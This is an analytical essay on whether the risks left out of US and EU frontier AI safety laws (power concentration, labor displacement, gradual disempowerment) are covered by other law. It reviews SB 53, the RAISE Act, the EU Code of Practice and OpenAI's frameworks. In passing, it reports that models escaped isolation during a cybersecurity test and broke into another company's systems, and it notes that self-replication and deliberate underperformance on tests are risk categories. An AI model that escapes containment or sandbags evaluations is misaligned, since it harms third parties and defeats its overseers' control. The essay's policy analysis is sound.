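# Whether the risks left out of AI safety duties belong to antitrust, constitutional or international law

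## The safety duties of AI developers and three risks they leave out

A developer duty requires a company that builds frontier AI models to assess, reduce or report certain risks. Legislatures impose some of these duties, and companies adopt others in their own policies. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Lawmakers usually identify them by the amount of computation used to train them.

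In the United States, AI developers' safety duties cover a short list of harms, chiefly help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over a model. Power concentration, labor displacement and gradual disempowerment are mostly missing from the list. Developers have no duty to assess or reduce these risks, even when their own models contribute to them. AI companies must also obey other laws, including antitrust law, and constitutions and treaties limit what governments may do with AI. Scholars disagree about whether antitrust law, constitutions and treaties cover the risks that the safety duties leave out.

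### What California requires

California passed the first American statute of this kind after one failed attempt. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have created a state board to oversee frontier developers. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for a new bill, SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and listed what legislators had given up in response to opposition: independent audits from 2030, a maximum penalty of $10 million, and the heavier duties for companies with revenues between $100 million and $500 million, which now face only lighter ones. The bill became law in September 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and took effect on January 1, 2026.

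The act binds two classes of company. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later rounds of training. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties fall on the large developers, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws.

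A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects the model from theft. California lets the company choose its own thresholds but legally requires it to follow its framework. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, unless it specifies another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report it.

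*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind this design. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own safeguards, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check it. The disclosures are supposed to inform later, firmer rules. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, also endorsed mandatory transparency as a starting point in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Others doubt that the checks will work. Only the state attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower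 tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Nearly all of these duties depend on how the act defines "catastrophic risk". A company's framework has to address catastrophic risk, its published assessments cover the same risk, and the special protection for whistleblowers covers dangers that result from it, along with violations of the act itself. If a risk falls outside the definition, a company can leave it out of its framework and assessments and still comply.

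The definition starts from a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model, or its use or release of that model, will materially contribute to harm on a certain scale. Either more than 50 people must die or suffer serious injury, or the cost in damaged and lost property must exceed $1 billion. The harm must also arise from a single incident. And in that incident the model must do one of three things:

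- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" exclude harm that accumulates. If 5,000 companies each replaced 40 employees with AI over six years, 200,000 jobs would be lost, and perhaps far more than $1 billion in pay, but nobody could name the incident that caused it. It is also doubtful that lost pay would count as "property", since the act covers tangible and intangible property without mentioning wages and expressly excludes losses in the value of shares. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an earlier draft covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or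 course of conduct", with a threshold of more than 100 people. The final version covers smaller disasters but drops the phrase that might have covered a long campaign of connected acts. Because the act never defines "incident", a court could perhaps treat a month of linked attacks as one, but it is hard to see how any court could treat a decade of economic change that way.

The list of routes separately limits what the definition covers, because it ends after the third item without a phrase such as "or similar conduct". If an army officer used a frontier model to plan the seizure of a parliament and 60 people died in the attempt, the case would meet the requirements for a single incident and for the number of deaths. But none of the three routes would apply if the model gave no help with weapons of mass destruction, acted under the officer's direction throughout and obeyed its user. Apart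 from the weapons route, the list covers only models that nobody is supervising or that have slipped out of control, so it leaves out an obedient model used by someone seeking power. Even a cyberattack meets the second route only when no human is meaningfully overseeing it.

Legislators then added several exemptions. One covers information already available elsewhere in much the same form. Another covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. The exemption that matters most for power concentration is for "lawful activity of the federal government", which the Assembly committee counted among the late changes that answered the bill's opponents. Under this exemption, a developer has no duty under the act to assess the possible consequences of a federal agency's lawful use of its model, however large. Unlawful federal activity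 is still covered by the definition if it fits one of the three routes. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. Limits on the federal government's lawful use of frontier models therefore have to come from another source.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to three of SB 53's definitions, all of which concern which models and companies the act covers. "Catastrophic risk" is not one of the three, so the legislature would have to widen that definition to include the excluded risks without this yearly recommendation. The act also states that its duties add to those under other laws, so a company that complies fully with it remains as exposed to an antitrust suit as it was before.

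### New York, Illinois and one company's own framework

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the single-incident requirement, the three routes to harm and the exemption for lawful federal activity. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and legislators removed that ban along with a requirement for yearly audits. But the original's list of harms also covered only weapons of mass destruction and autonomous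 conduct by a model, so both versions left out the excluded risks.

New York goes further than California in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and the penalty for a repeat violation can reach $3 million. A privately held developer must also tell the state who owns 5 percent or more of it. That is the closest the act comes to addressing who controls a frontier company, but nobody has to assess what the owners could do with their position. The office that administers the act can make rules, and from 2028 it can recommend changes to any part of the statute, so New York, unlike California, has a regular occasion to revisit the definition.

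Illinois followed in July 2026 and became the first state to require independent audits, starting in 2028, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The auditors will check whether a company complies with the law's section on safety frameworks, but they will not look for risks the law leaves out. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the law's definition of the risks it covers, which has the same elements as California's: weapons assistance, autonomous attacks and escape from the developer's control. Congress may yet displace all three laws, because a Senate draft would override state rules on AI (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

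OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how a company puts such rules into practice. OpenAI wrote it to satisfy both the California act and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments whose list of risks was disputed. The framework adopts California's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident as one example of severe harm. It covers four categories of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

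For three of the four, OpenAI sorts models into tiers by capability. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the second tier when it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches the third when it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can run the whole production of a biological agent without human intervention. Testers can try to measure these abilities before a model goes on sale, and OpenAI commits to withholding a model whose remaining risk is too high. Some of the tiers are still tentative, especially those for loss of control.

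Harmful manipulation comes from the European rules and has no counterpart in California's definition. It includes influence operations, election interference and other campaigns that undermine democratic processes, so it is closer to power concentration than anything in the American statutes. It is also the least developed of the four categories. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", has set out no tiers, and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. The category would cover a political party that used a model to deceive voters, but not obviously a government that used one to replace its civil servants. No category in the framework concerns jobs. OpenAI keeps a second document, its Preparedness Framework, for practices that may go beyond what the law requires.

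### The three excluded risks

California's legislators knew about at least some of the risks that SB 53 leaves out. The Assembly committee's analysis of the bill used a classification from the *International AI Safety Report*, which nearly 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025. The classification includes "systemic" risks from widespread reliance on AI, such as labor market disruption and market concentration. The committee noted that workforce displacement had already had real-world effects, while loss of control and mass harm by malicious users were less established and still under debate. Yet the act imposes duties for the less established harms and none for displacement. The strength of the evidence therefore cannot explain why the act covers some harms and not others, though its supporters could answer that a rare disaster may deserve a safety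 law more than a common hardship does.

Power concentration means that a small group gains control over economic or political decisions that others can no longer check. The officer who seizes a parliament is a political example. A commercial example would be a company whose model runs a country's hospitals, banks and ministries. If the country had no practical substitute for the model, the company could dictate terms to all of them. The Assembly committee saw the beginnings of this in the market for frontier models, which a few large firms dominate because the models cost so much to build.

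Labor displacement is the replacement of human work by AI on a scale that lowers employment or wages. If one insurance company replaces 2,700 of its 3,000 claims handlers with AI agents, this is an ordinary layoff, and those workers may find similar work elsewhere. Once most insurers have done the same, the skill loses its market value, and people who trained for years compete for whatever jobs remain.

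Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as these come to depend less on people. It can happen without any particular event. For example, a government that once relied on taxes from wages might come to draw most of its revenue from companies largely run by AI systems. It would still hold elections, but a strike would no longer threaten its budget, and its officials would have less and less reason to care what ordinary taxpayers want.

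These risks can make one another worse. People who lose their jobs also lose the ability to strike, which removes one check on whoever holds power, and mass displacement is an obvious way for a state to stop needing its citizens. The risks can also occur separately. A coup can succeed in a country with full employment, and a country with few jobs could remain a working democracy if it supported its people well. The biggest difference is that power concentration benefits someone whom a court or an electorate could in principle stop, while gradual disempowerment may benefit no one. Even the owners of AI companies could lose control as competition pushes them to hand more decisions to AI.

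### Two positions on the narrow scope

Defenders of the narrow scope argue that a developer should answer for what it can test and control. A company can test whether its model helps a novice make a pathogen, and can hold the model back if it does. It cannot test how the model will affect wages in ten years, and it has no mandate to decide how a society should share out work or power. That mandate belongs to competition authorities, courts, legislatures and treaty bodies, many of which have long experience with such decisions. On this view, adding broad social risks to a safety law would distract companies from the disasters they are best placed to prevent.

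Critics reply that those other instruments were designed for other problems. Antitrust law deals with conduct and mergers that harm competition, constitutions mostly restrain governments rather than private companies, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. A harm that builds up through many lawful decisions may not trigger any of them until it is irreversible. Developers learn what their models can do before anyone else. The critics conclude that a duty limited to the listed harms leaves no one obliged even to look for the excluded risks.

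## The argument for keeping developer duties narrow

The case for narrow duties rests on five premises. No single author seems to defend all of them, so the argument below combines premises from OpenAI and from the experts who drafted the European Union's code for AI developers with one from economics. The last premise is that other laws can deal with the excluded risks. If only that premise is false, developers may still be the wrong party to carry the duty, but no one else would have a duty to address those risks.

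### 1. A duty to demonstrate safety makes sense only where tests can show something

To show that a model is safe, a company has to run tests that the model could fail. Companies can do this for biological weapons. OpenAI tests whether a model gives useful help at each of five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release. Nobody has a comparable test for a model's effect on the tax base in 2040. A company required to show safety in that respect could either withhold its models or submit a written argument that a regulator could hardly evaluate.

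OpenAI applies a version of this premise to itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most serious risks, reserves its closest tracking for capabilities whose risks meet five criteria:

- *Plausible*: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: the company can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
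- *Severe*: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- *Net new*: without frontier AI, existing tools (such as those of 2021) could not produce the outcome at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that actor.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could remedy it.

Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. The criteria date from April 2025 and still seem to apply. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework but did not mention the criteria, and no newer version had appeared by early December.

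Tests that work can change what a company does. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its new model Astra might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the framework's two levels. Partly for that reason, it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the threshold. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step guidance. Testing can also be dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that models escaped their isolation during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

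The excluded risks do unevenly on the five criteria.

| Criterion | Power concentration | Labor displacement | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes: AI could replace soldiers and officials who might refuse to join a coup | Yes | Yes, but the path is long and disputed |
| Measurable | Partly: testers can check whether a model helps with an illegal seizure of power | Weakly: tests show which tasks a model can do, not whom employers will dismiss | No established test |
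| Severe | Yes | Yes, if lost pay counts as economic damage | Unclear: people could lose influence without dying or becoming poorer |
| Net new | Partly: coups are old, but coups with very few helpers would be new | Partly: machines have long replaced workers, but not in most office work at once | Yes: states have always depended on people |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Often: a coup is fast and can be hard to reverse | Mostly no: losses build up over years and governments can compensate people | Slow, but perhaps irreversible |

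The last criterion is the hardest for labor displacement to meet. If 5 million workers each lost a job that paid $60,000, they would lose $300 billion a year in total, a scale that OpenAI calls severe. But the losses would probably build up over several years, and a government could replace much of the income through taxes and benefits. The obvious problem with gradual disempowerment is measuring it. A model that writes excellent tax rulings might free officials to listen to citizens or might replace the officials, and testing the model alone can't show which will happen.

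Power concentration comes much closer to meeting this standard. Testers can ask a model to help plan a coup, or look for signs that someone has secretly trained it to serve one person's interests. These tests would not show who has the army's loyalty, but OpenAI treats tests of biological knowledge as useful evidence even though they don't show who has a laboratory.

A risk that fails the criteria may still deserve a developer's attention. OpenAI has a second group, "Research Categories", for capabilities that it cannot yet measure rigorously or that matter mainly because they could undermine its safeguards. They include a model's ability to replicate itself and to underperform deliberately on tests. OpenAI works on better descriptions of how these capabilities could cause harm, tries to develop tests, and shares summaries where it can. Nuclear weapons are in this group partly because studying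 them fully requires classified information. If difficulty of measurement is a reason to research these risks, it could also be a reason to research gradual disempowerment.

OpenAI's treatment of persuasion also counts against a strict reading of the premise. The company once tracked persuasion as a risk category, but the 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework removed it because it did not fit the criteria and because many of its problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigned it to other policies, including limits on using OpenAI's products for political campaigning. European rules then led OpenAI to assess persuasion again, as harmful manipulation, in its governance framework.

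Defenders can reply that this assessment is still thin, and that economists with payroll records will learn more about job losses than a developer's safety team would. They are probably right about jobs. Their argument is less convincing for power concentration, where much of the evidence is inside the model and the company. The premise is a good reason not to demand proof of safety where no proof is possible, but a weak reason not to ask developers to investigate.

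### 2. A developer should answer only for what it controls

Suppose a bank buys access to a model and dismisses 400 of its 900 loan officers. The developer has no say in the bank's staffing and may never hear of the layoffs, so holding it responsible for them seems unfair and probably useless. On cybersecurity, OpenAI similarly wants governments to require developers, hosting services, businesses and users each to secure "the systems they control".

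The most detailed dispute over this principle took place in the European Union. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", and its definition of that term contains both narrow and broad language. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also be able to spread widely through the businesses that build on the model, and have a significant impact on the European market. That impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The condition about capabilities suggests a short list of dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, but harm to "society as a whole" could include mass unemployment.

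The details went into a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the act. The European Commission appointed independent experts to write it. According to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*, the experts' first draft, in November 2024, named six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination.

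A month later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reduced the six to five by treating automated research as part of losing control. One consideration the experts published for their choices was whether a risk "can be meaningfully assessed at the level of model providers", which is close to the premise about control. They added that a developer might sometimes be able to assess a risk without being able to reduce it. Companies also had to consider a second, looser list, which included failures caused by general reliance on a few models and large-scale harm to economic stability and human agency. These overlap with all three excluded risks.

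The experts presented the third draft on March 11, 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). It moved discrimination to the second list and made that whole list optional. Four risks remained compulsory: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The optional list also included privacy, freedom of expression, critical infrastructure, financial stability and democratic processes. In *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (2025), Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris called it "shockingly broad". Two of them had taken part in the drafting, and the third had helped write the AI Act as a parliamentary staffer.

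One of the drafters' reasons for keeping developers' duties narrow was that developers have limited control over how their models are used. As the law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarizes the argument, people can use a general-purpose model in many ways that its developer does not directly know about, so the businesses that build applications should be responsible when those applications violate human rights. Another reason was based on the act's definition of systemic risk. If a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, a harm that weaker models also cause does not qualify.

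The Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, disputed that reading in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It argued that the rules already covered only powerful models, and that the draft now also required each risk to arise from the abilities that made the model powerful. A model that treated millions of job applicants unfairly might escape if the harm reached that scale only because thousands of employers used it. CDT added that discrimination could meet even the drafters' test, because research had found that larger models can be more prejudiced against speakers of African American English while understanding the dialect better. CDT (2025) also published a joint letter in which civil society groups complained that the draft departed from the international scientific consensus on AI risks.

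In late March, Brando Benifei, who had led the AI Act negotiations for the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states, sent a letter with several colleagues to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology. They wrote that they had never meant the assessment of risks to democracy and fundamental rights to be voluntary. On their reading, a model's capabilities or reach determine whether the rules apply, and the developer of a covered model must assess every kind of risk the act names. They also objected that a voluntary code was narrowing a law that elected legislators had agreed on.

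The final text of July 2025, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, was a compromise that keeps the four compulsory risks but replaces the optional list with a duty to look for others. A company must first list the risks its model might pose, drawing on examples that include economic security, democratic processes and "concentration of power". It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic. For each risk it judges systemic, it must describe how the harm could happen, estimate its probability and severity, and hold the model back if the risk is unacceptable. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, Torchio and Goodgeri (2025) welcomed the end of the two-level list but wanted discrimination added at the next review, due by 2027.

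On paper, a European developer duty can extend to power concentration, which the American statutes leave out. But the company decides which risks qualify, and the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities remains. The experts who led the drafting also urged the Commission to say that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. The results so far look modest, since OpenAI's governance framework covers only the code's four compulsory risks.

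Critics of the premise say control is a matter of degree. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues point out that developers are often the only ones who can inspect and clean their training data. CDT found that the third draft gave downstream businesses little information about that data, even though it left them to deal with the consequences. Developers do not control terrorists either, but they are still expected to test whether their models could help with weapons.

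The best reply is that a developer can train a model to refuse the terrorist, but training it to refuse ordinary loan applications would ruin the product, and if the developer withheld the model, the bank would probably buy a rival's. Competition creates a similar problem for the listed harms. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. Responsibility should depend on whether some decision about the model would lower the risk. One company's decision may do very little to prevent layoffs, but it may do a lot to prevent power concentration, because a developer can refuse to sell a single government exclusive access, or can train its model not to help rig an election. The premise is therefore a much stronger reason to excuse developers from responsibility for layoffs than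 for coups.

### 3. A regulator with many aims serves none well, so each goal needs its own instrument

This premise comes from the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who argued in *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952) that a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has independent targets. In the simplest version, the targets are a list *y* of *n* numbers, the instruments are a list *x* of *m* numbers, and *y = Ax + b*. The matrix *A* shows how strongly each instrument affects each target, and *b* is the effect of everything the government does not control. The government can reach every combination of targets only if *A* has rank *n*, which requires *m ≥ n*. With fewer instruments than targets, it has more equations than unknowns and can usually satisfy only some of them.

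Suppose a regulator's only power is to delay new models. Developers need three months to fix their safeguards against weapons, but it would take a delay of 14 months to slow layoffs enough for retraining to keep up. If the regulator chooses three months, too many people lose their jobs at once. If it chooses 14, patients wait an extra 11 months for medical tools that were already safe. A government that can also pay for retraining avoids this dilemma, because it can delay models for three months and help workers separately.

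The rule does not always require a second instrument. In the same example, if the government only wants to keep weapons risk and layoffs below certain ceilings, the 14-month delay achieves both, though at a high cost. The rule also concerns the number of instruments, not the number of agencies, so one agency can pursue several goals. A regulator that can delay models, demand information and charge fees has three instruments, and the US Federal Reserve has a legal mandate to pursue both stable prices and maximum employment. The rule does not settle which instrument should serve which goal. For that, the economist Robert Mundell proposed in 1962 that each instrument be used for the goal on which it has the greatest relative effect. None of this helps if the second instrument does not exist. Workers gain nothing from a safety regulator that ignores layoffs if nobody funds retraining.

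A separate argument is that a regulator with broad duties may neglect some of them. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer rewards only the tasks that are easy to measure, workers neglect the others. By the same logic, a regulator whose reputation depends on preventing cyberattacks might treat a report on gradual disempowerment as paperwork, or its staff might spend months on such reports and miss an attack.

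In the European debate, the experts who led the drafting of the code came closest to this premise. In their statement on the final European Commission text, they said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would carry the duties, and they wanted enforcement to focus on the frontier. They also warned that the EU's AI Office had too few people and that nobody there had the job of following the latest developments. But they proposed expanding the office's safety unit to 100 staff and adding a team to look ahead, and a staff shortage is at least as much a reason to hire as to keep the mandate narrow.

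The premise counts more against making a safety regulator responsible for employment policy than against requiring developers to share what they know. For example, a developer could send a labor ministry its forecast of which office tasks the next model will be able to do, with little involvement from the safety regulator.

### 4. Choices about jobs and political power belong to legislatures and voters

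A developer might expect its new model to eliminate half of all translation jobs and hold it back for two years to protect the translators. The translators would benefit, but small exporters would keep paying for translations they could have had almost for free. A legislature could reasonably make that trade, but nobody elected the company to make it. The problem is worse with political power, because a developer that cut off a lawful government it thought was becoming too strong would itself be exercising a great deal of unchecked power.

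OpenAI comes close to this view but does not quite state it. Its June public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) discusses workers and the economic transition under a separate heading from frontier model safety. The company also calls on governments to establish "democratic governance" for frontier AI. Neither position implies that developers should have no duty to study their effects on jobs or political power.

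A duty to assess a risk leaves voters free to decide what to do about it. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study and publish the environmental effects of major projects, but it does not forbid them to go ahead with a harmful one. A similar duty for AI developers would give legislators information that they cannot easily get elsewhere, since companies test their models before anyone outside can use them. A legislature that created the duty would also be making the kind of democratic choice that the premise calls for. In Europe, appointed experts narrowed the duties that elected legislators had wanted to be broader.

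Defenders of narrow duties can answer that whoever writes an assessment also shapes the decision. A company has an interest in predicting that its product will create more jobs than it destroys, and a busy legislature may simply accept the prediction. This problem is real, but a legislature could reduce it by requiring companies to hand over test results and data on how customers use their models, and having a public agency draw the conclusions.

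Voters can also settle these questions only while they have power over their government. If an official used AI to escape elections, or a state stopped needing its citizens' taxes and labor, voters would lose the means to correct the mistake. This is a smaller worry for job losses, because a democracy that reacts late can still raise taxes or change its labor laws. Leaving the other two excluded risks to voters works only if they act early, which requires warning.

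### 5. Other instruments can handle what is left

The European drafters stated this premise when they explained their third draft. CDT quotes them as saying that the risks on the optional list were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest technology companies. American defenders of narrow duties would point to antitrust law, the Constitution and social policy.

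CDT found that each of the European laws it examined could miss an AI developer. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems rather than the models inside them, and many systems fall outside its high-risk categories. Even for high-risk systems, the builder must manage only the risks that it can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so this duty may not cover a flaw in the underlying model. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act binds only companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and it mainly regulates their established platform services. Regulators have to decide case by case whether data protection law applies to a given model.

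CDT was mostly concerned with discrimination and privacy, so its findings do not apply directly to the excluded risks. The Digital Markets Act, for example, deals with market power, so it should be more useful against a dominant AI company than against a biased model. But none of these laws was designed to address large-scale job loss or a state that gradually stops needing its people.

Defenders of narrow duties can concede that existing laws have gaps, because a developer duty may not be the best way to fill them. A legislature could extend the Digital Markets Act to AI models, for example, and that might be easier than inventing a test for gradual disempowerment. But amendments take years, and somebody has to notice the gap first. To show that other laws cover these risks, defenders also have to establish whom each law binds, what triggers it, and whether a remedy would arrive in time.

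## What it takes for an existing law to cover a risk

### Three meanings of "belongs to"

Someone who says that power concentration belongs to antitrust law could mean any of three things:

- *The law already covers it.* If a company used AI to gain economic power that nobody could check, a competition authority could take it to court today with a good chance of stopping it.
- *The law would handle it better than a safety duty.* Authorities might first have to use powers they have neglected, or a legislature might have to amend the law.
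- *A new rule should be built there.* No current law deals with the problem, but competition authorities have the economists and investigators to enforce one.

A single counterexample can show that current law leaves part of a risk uncovered. Suppose every hospital in a country buys the same AI model simply because it is the best. If antitrust law allows this, it does not cover the power the developer gains over the hospitals.

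Critics mostly attack the claim that current law already covers the omitted risks, as CDT did in Europe, but defenders of the omissions often don't need that claim. They can argue that California should keep power concentration out of its safety act by showing only that a rule would work better elsewhere, such as in an amended antitrust law.

But an amendment protects no one until it passes, so anyone who defends the exclusions by relying on one can no longer say that other laws already cover the excluded risks. It would also be unfair to compare an ideal antitrust law that Congress might pass with the safety act that California actually passed. A fair comparison would use amended versions of both laws and account for how likely each is to pass.

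*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) lists several factors that help with such a comparison, including whether a law prevents harm or responds to it afterwards, whether anyone can realistically enforce it, and who could avoid the harm at the lowest cost. These factors often conflict. Spreading AI development among more companies, for example by breaking up a dominant developer, could reduce that developer's power but may make enforcement harder, because safety regulators would have more companies to watch.

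### Six questions about coverage

Whether a law covers a risk today depends on the answers to six questions. For example, a town might take its drinking water from a river downstream from a tannery that releases chromium.

1. *Whom does the law bind?* A law that applies only to city sewage plants does nothing about the tannery.
2. *What triggers it?* If the law applies only to releases above 50 kilograms a year, the tannery can release 49, and so can nine others upstream.
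3. *Does the law recognize the harm?* If it counts sick people but not dead fish, someone who fishes for a living may have no claim.
4. *What remedy follows?* A court might order the tannery to stop, or it might impose a $2,000 fine that costs less than a filter.
5. *Does the remedy come in time?* A court order after 11 years of litigation will not undo the damage.
6. *Who enforces the law, and how independent is the enforcer of the source of the risk?* If only the mayor can sue, and the tannery pays most of the town's taxes, the mayor may prefer to leave it alone.

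A bad enough answer to any one of these questions can make the rest irrelevant. For example, a strict limit on chromium is useless if the mayor never sues. Independence matters especially for power concentration, because the government that would have to enforce the law may be the one gaining too much power.

### Five kinds of gap

Gaps can arise in at least five ways:

- *No rule.* The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) gives the example of crypto, which grew rapidly without any overarching federal policy. By August 2026 the prospects of a bill to regulate the crypto market had dimmed and some agencies were developing frameworks of their own, as Volkova reported in *Here's what a CLARITY-free crypto market structure looks like* (2026).
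- *A rule on the wrong party.* Large American banks have had to meet stricter federal requirements since the 2008 financial crisis, but large financial companies that are not banks do not. The Congressional Research Service notes the concern that this pushes risky business out of banks and into companies that the requirements do not reach.
- *A threshold never met.* In 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency banned most products containing asbestos. A court threw out most of the ban two years later because the agency had not shown that it was the least burdensome way to reduce the risk. The agency banned no other existing chemical under that provision until after Congress rewrote it in 2016.
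- *A rule not enforced, or enforced too late.* The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had the power to stop Bernard Madoff's investment fraud and received detailed complaints about him for years. The fraud ended only when he confessed in December 2008.
- *Two rules that block each other.* American states regulate health insurance, but a federal law of 1974 prevents them from applying those rules to health plans that employers fund themselves. For decades, federal law said little about what such plans had to cover.

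Each kind of gap needs a different fix. A new law against fraud would not have stopped Madoff, because fraud was already illegal. More inspectors would not have saved the US asbestos ban, because a court overturned most of it.

### When laws overlap

A new rule that closes a gap can also create an overlap, in which several agencies claim authority over the same company or activity. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that significant overlap between financial regulators had led to inconsistent supervision, according to American Banker. Similarly, a competition authority might order an AI developer to share its model with rivals while a safety regulator orders it to restrict access to the same model.

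Overlapping authority can even cause gaps. In *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003), the law professor William Buzbee argued that when many agencies could deal with a problem and none is mainly responsible, each has a reason to leave it to the others. An agency that acts bears the cost and the political risk but may get little of the credit.

Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi took a more favorable view of overlapping powers in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012). They argued that overlap is common and hard to eliminate, so making agencies coordinate is often more practical than merging them. A second agency may also catch what the first one misses. The problems overlap causes are therefore a good reason to choose a lead agency, but a weaker reason to leave a risk out of the safety duties.

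### AIG before 2008

The American insurance group AIG had many regulators, but none prevented its collapse. In 2007 it had $1 trillion in assets and operated in 130 countries. One subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, sold credit default swaps, in which the seller receives regular payments and promises to cover the buyer's losses if a loan or bond defaults. These swaps were much like insurance, but the law did not treat them as insurance.

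*Statement of Michael E. Finn* (2010) describes what happened next. Finn was a regional director at AIG's federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The subsidiary decided to stop selling the swaps in December 2005, when it already had $80 billion in obligations. Most of the securities behind the riskiest swaps were American subprime mortgages, which began to fail in 2007. On September 15, 2008, rating agencies downgraded AIG, which entitled its customers to demand collateral it could not supply. The next day the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it $85 billion, and the government took about 80 percent of the company.

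On paper, AIG had a supervisor for the whole group. It had opened a savings bank in 2000, which brought its parent company under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency responsible for savings banks. OTS could examine the parent and its subsidiaries, but the savings bank held only about a thousandth of the group's assets.

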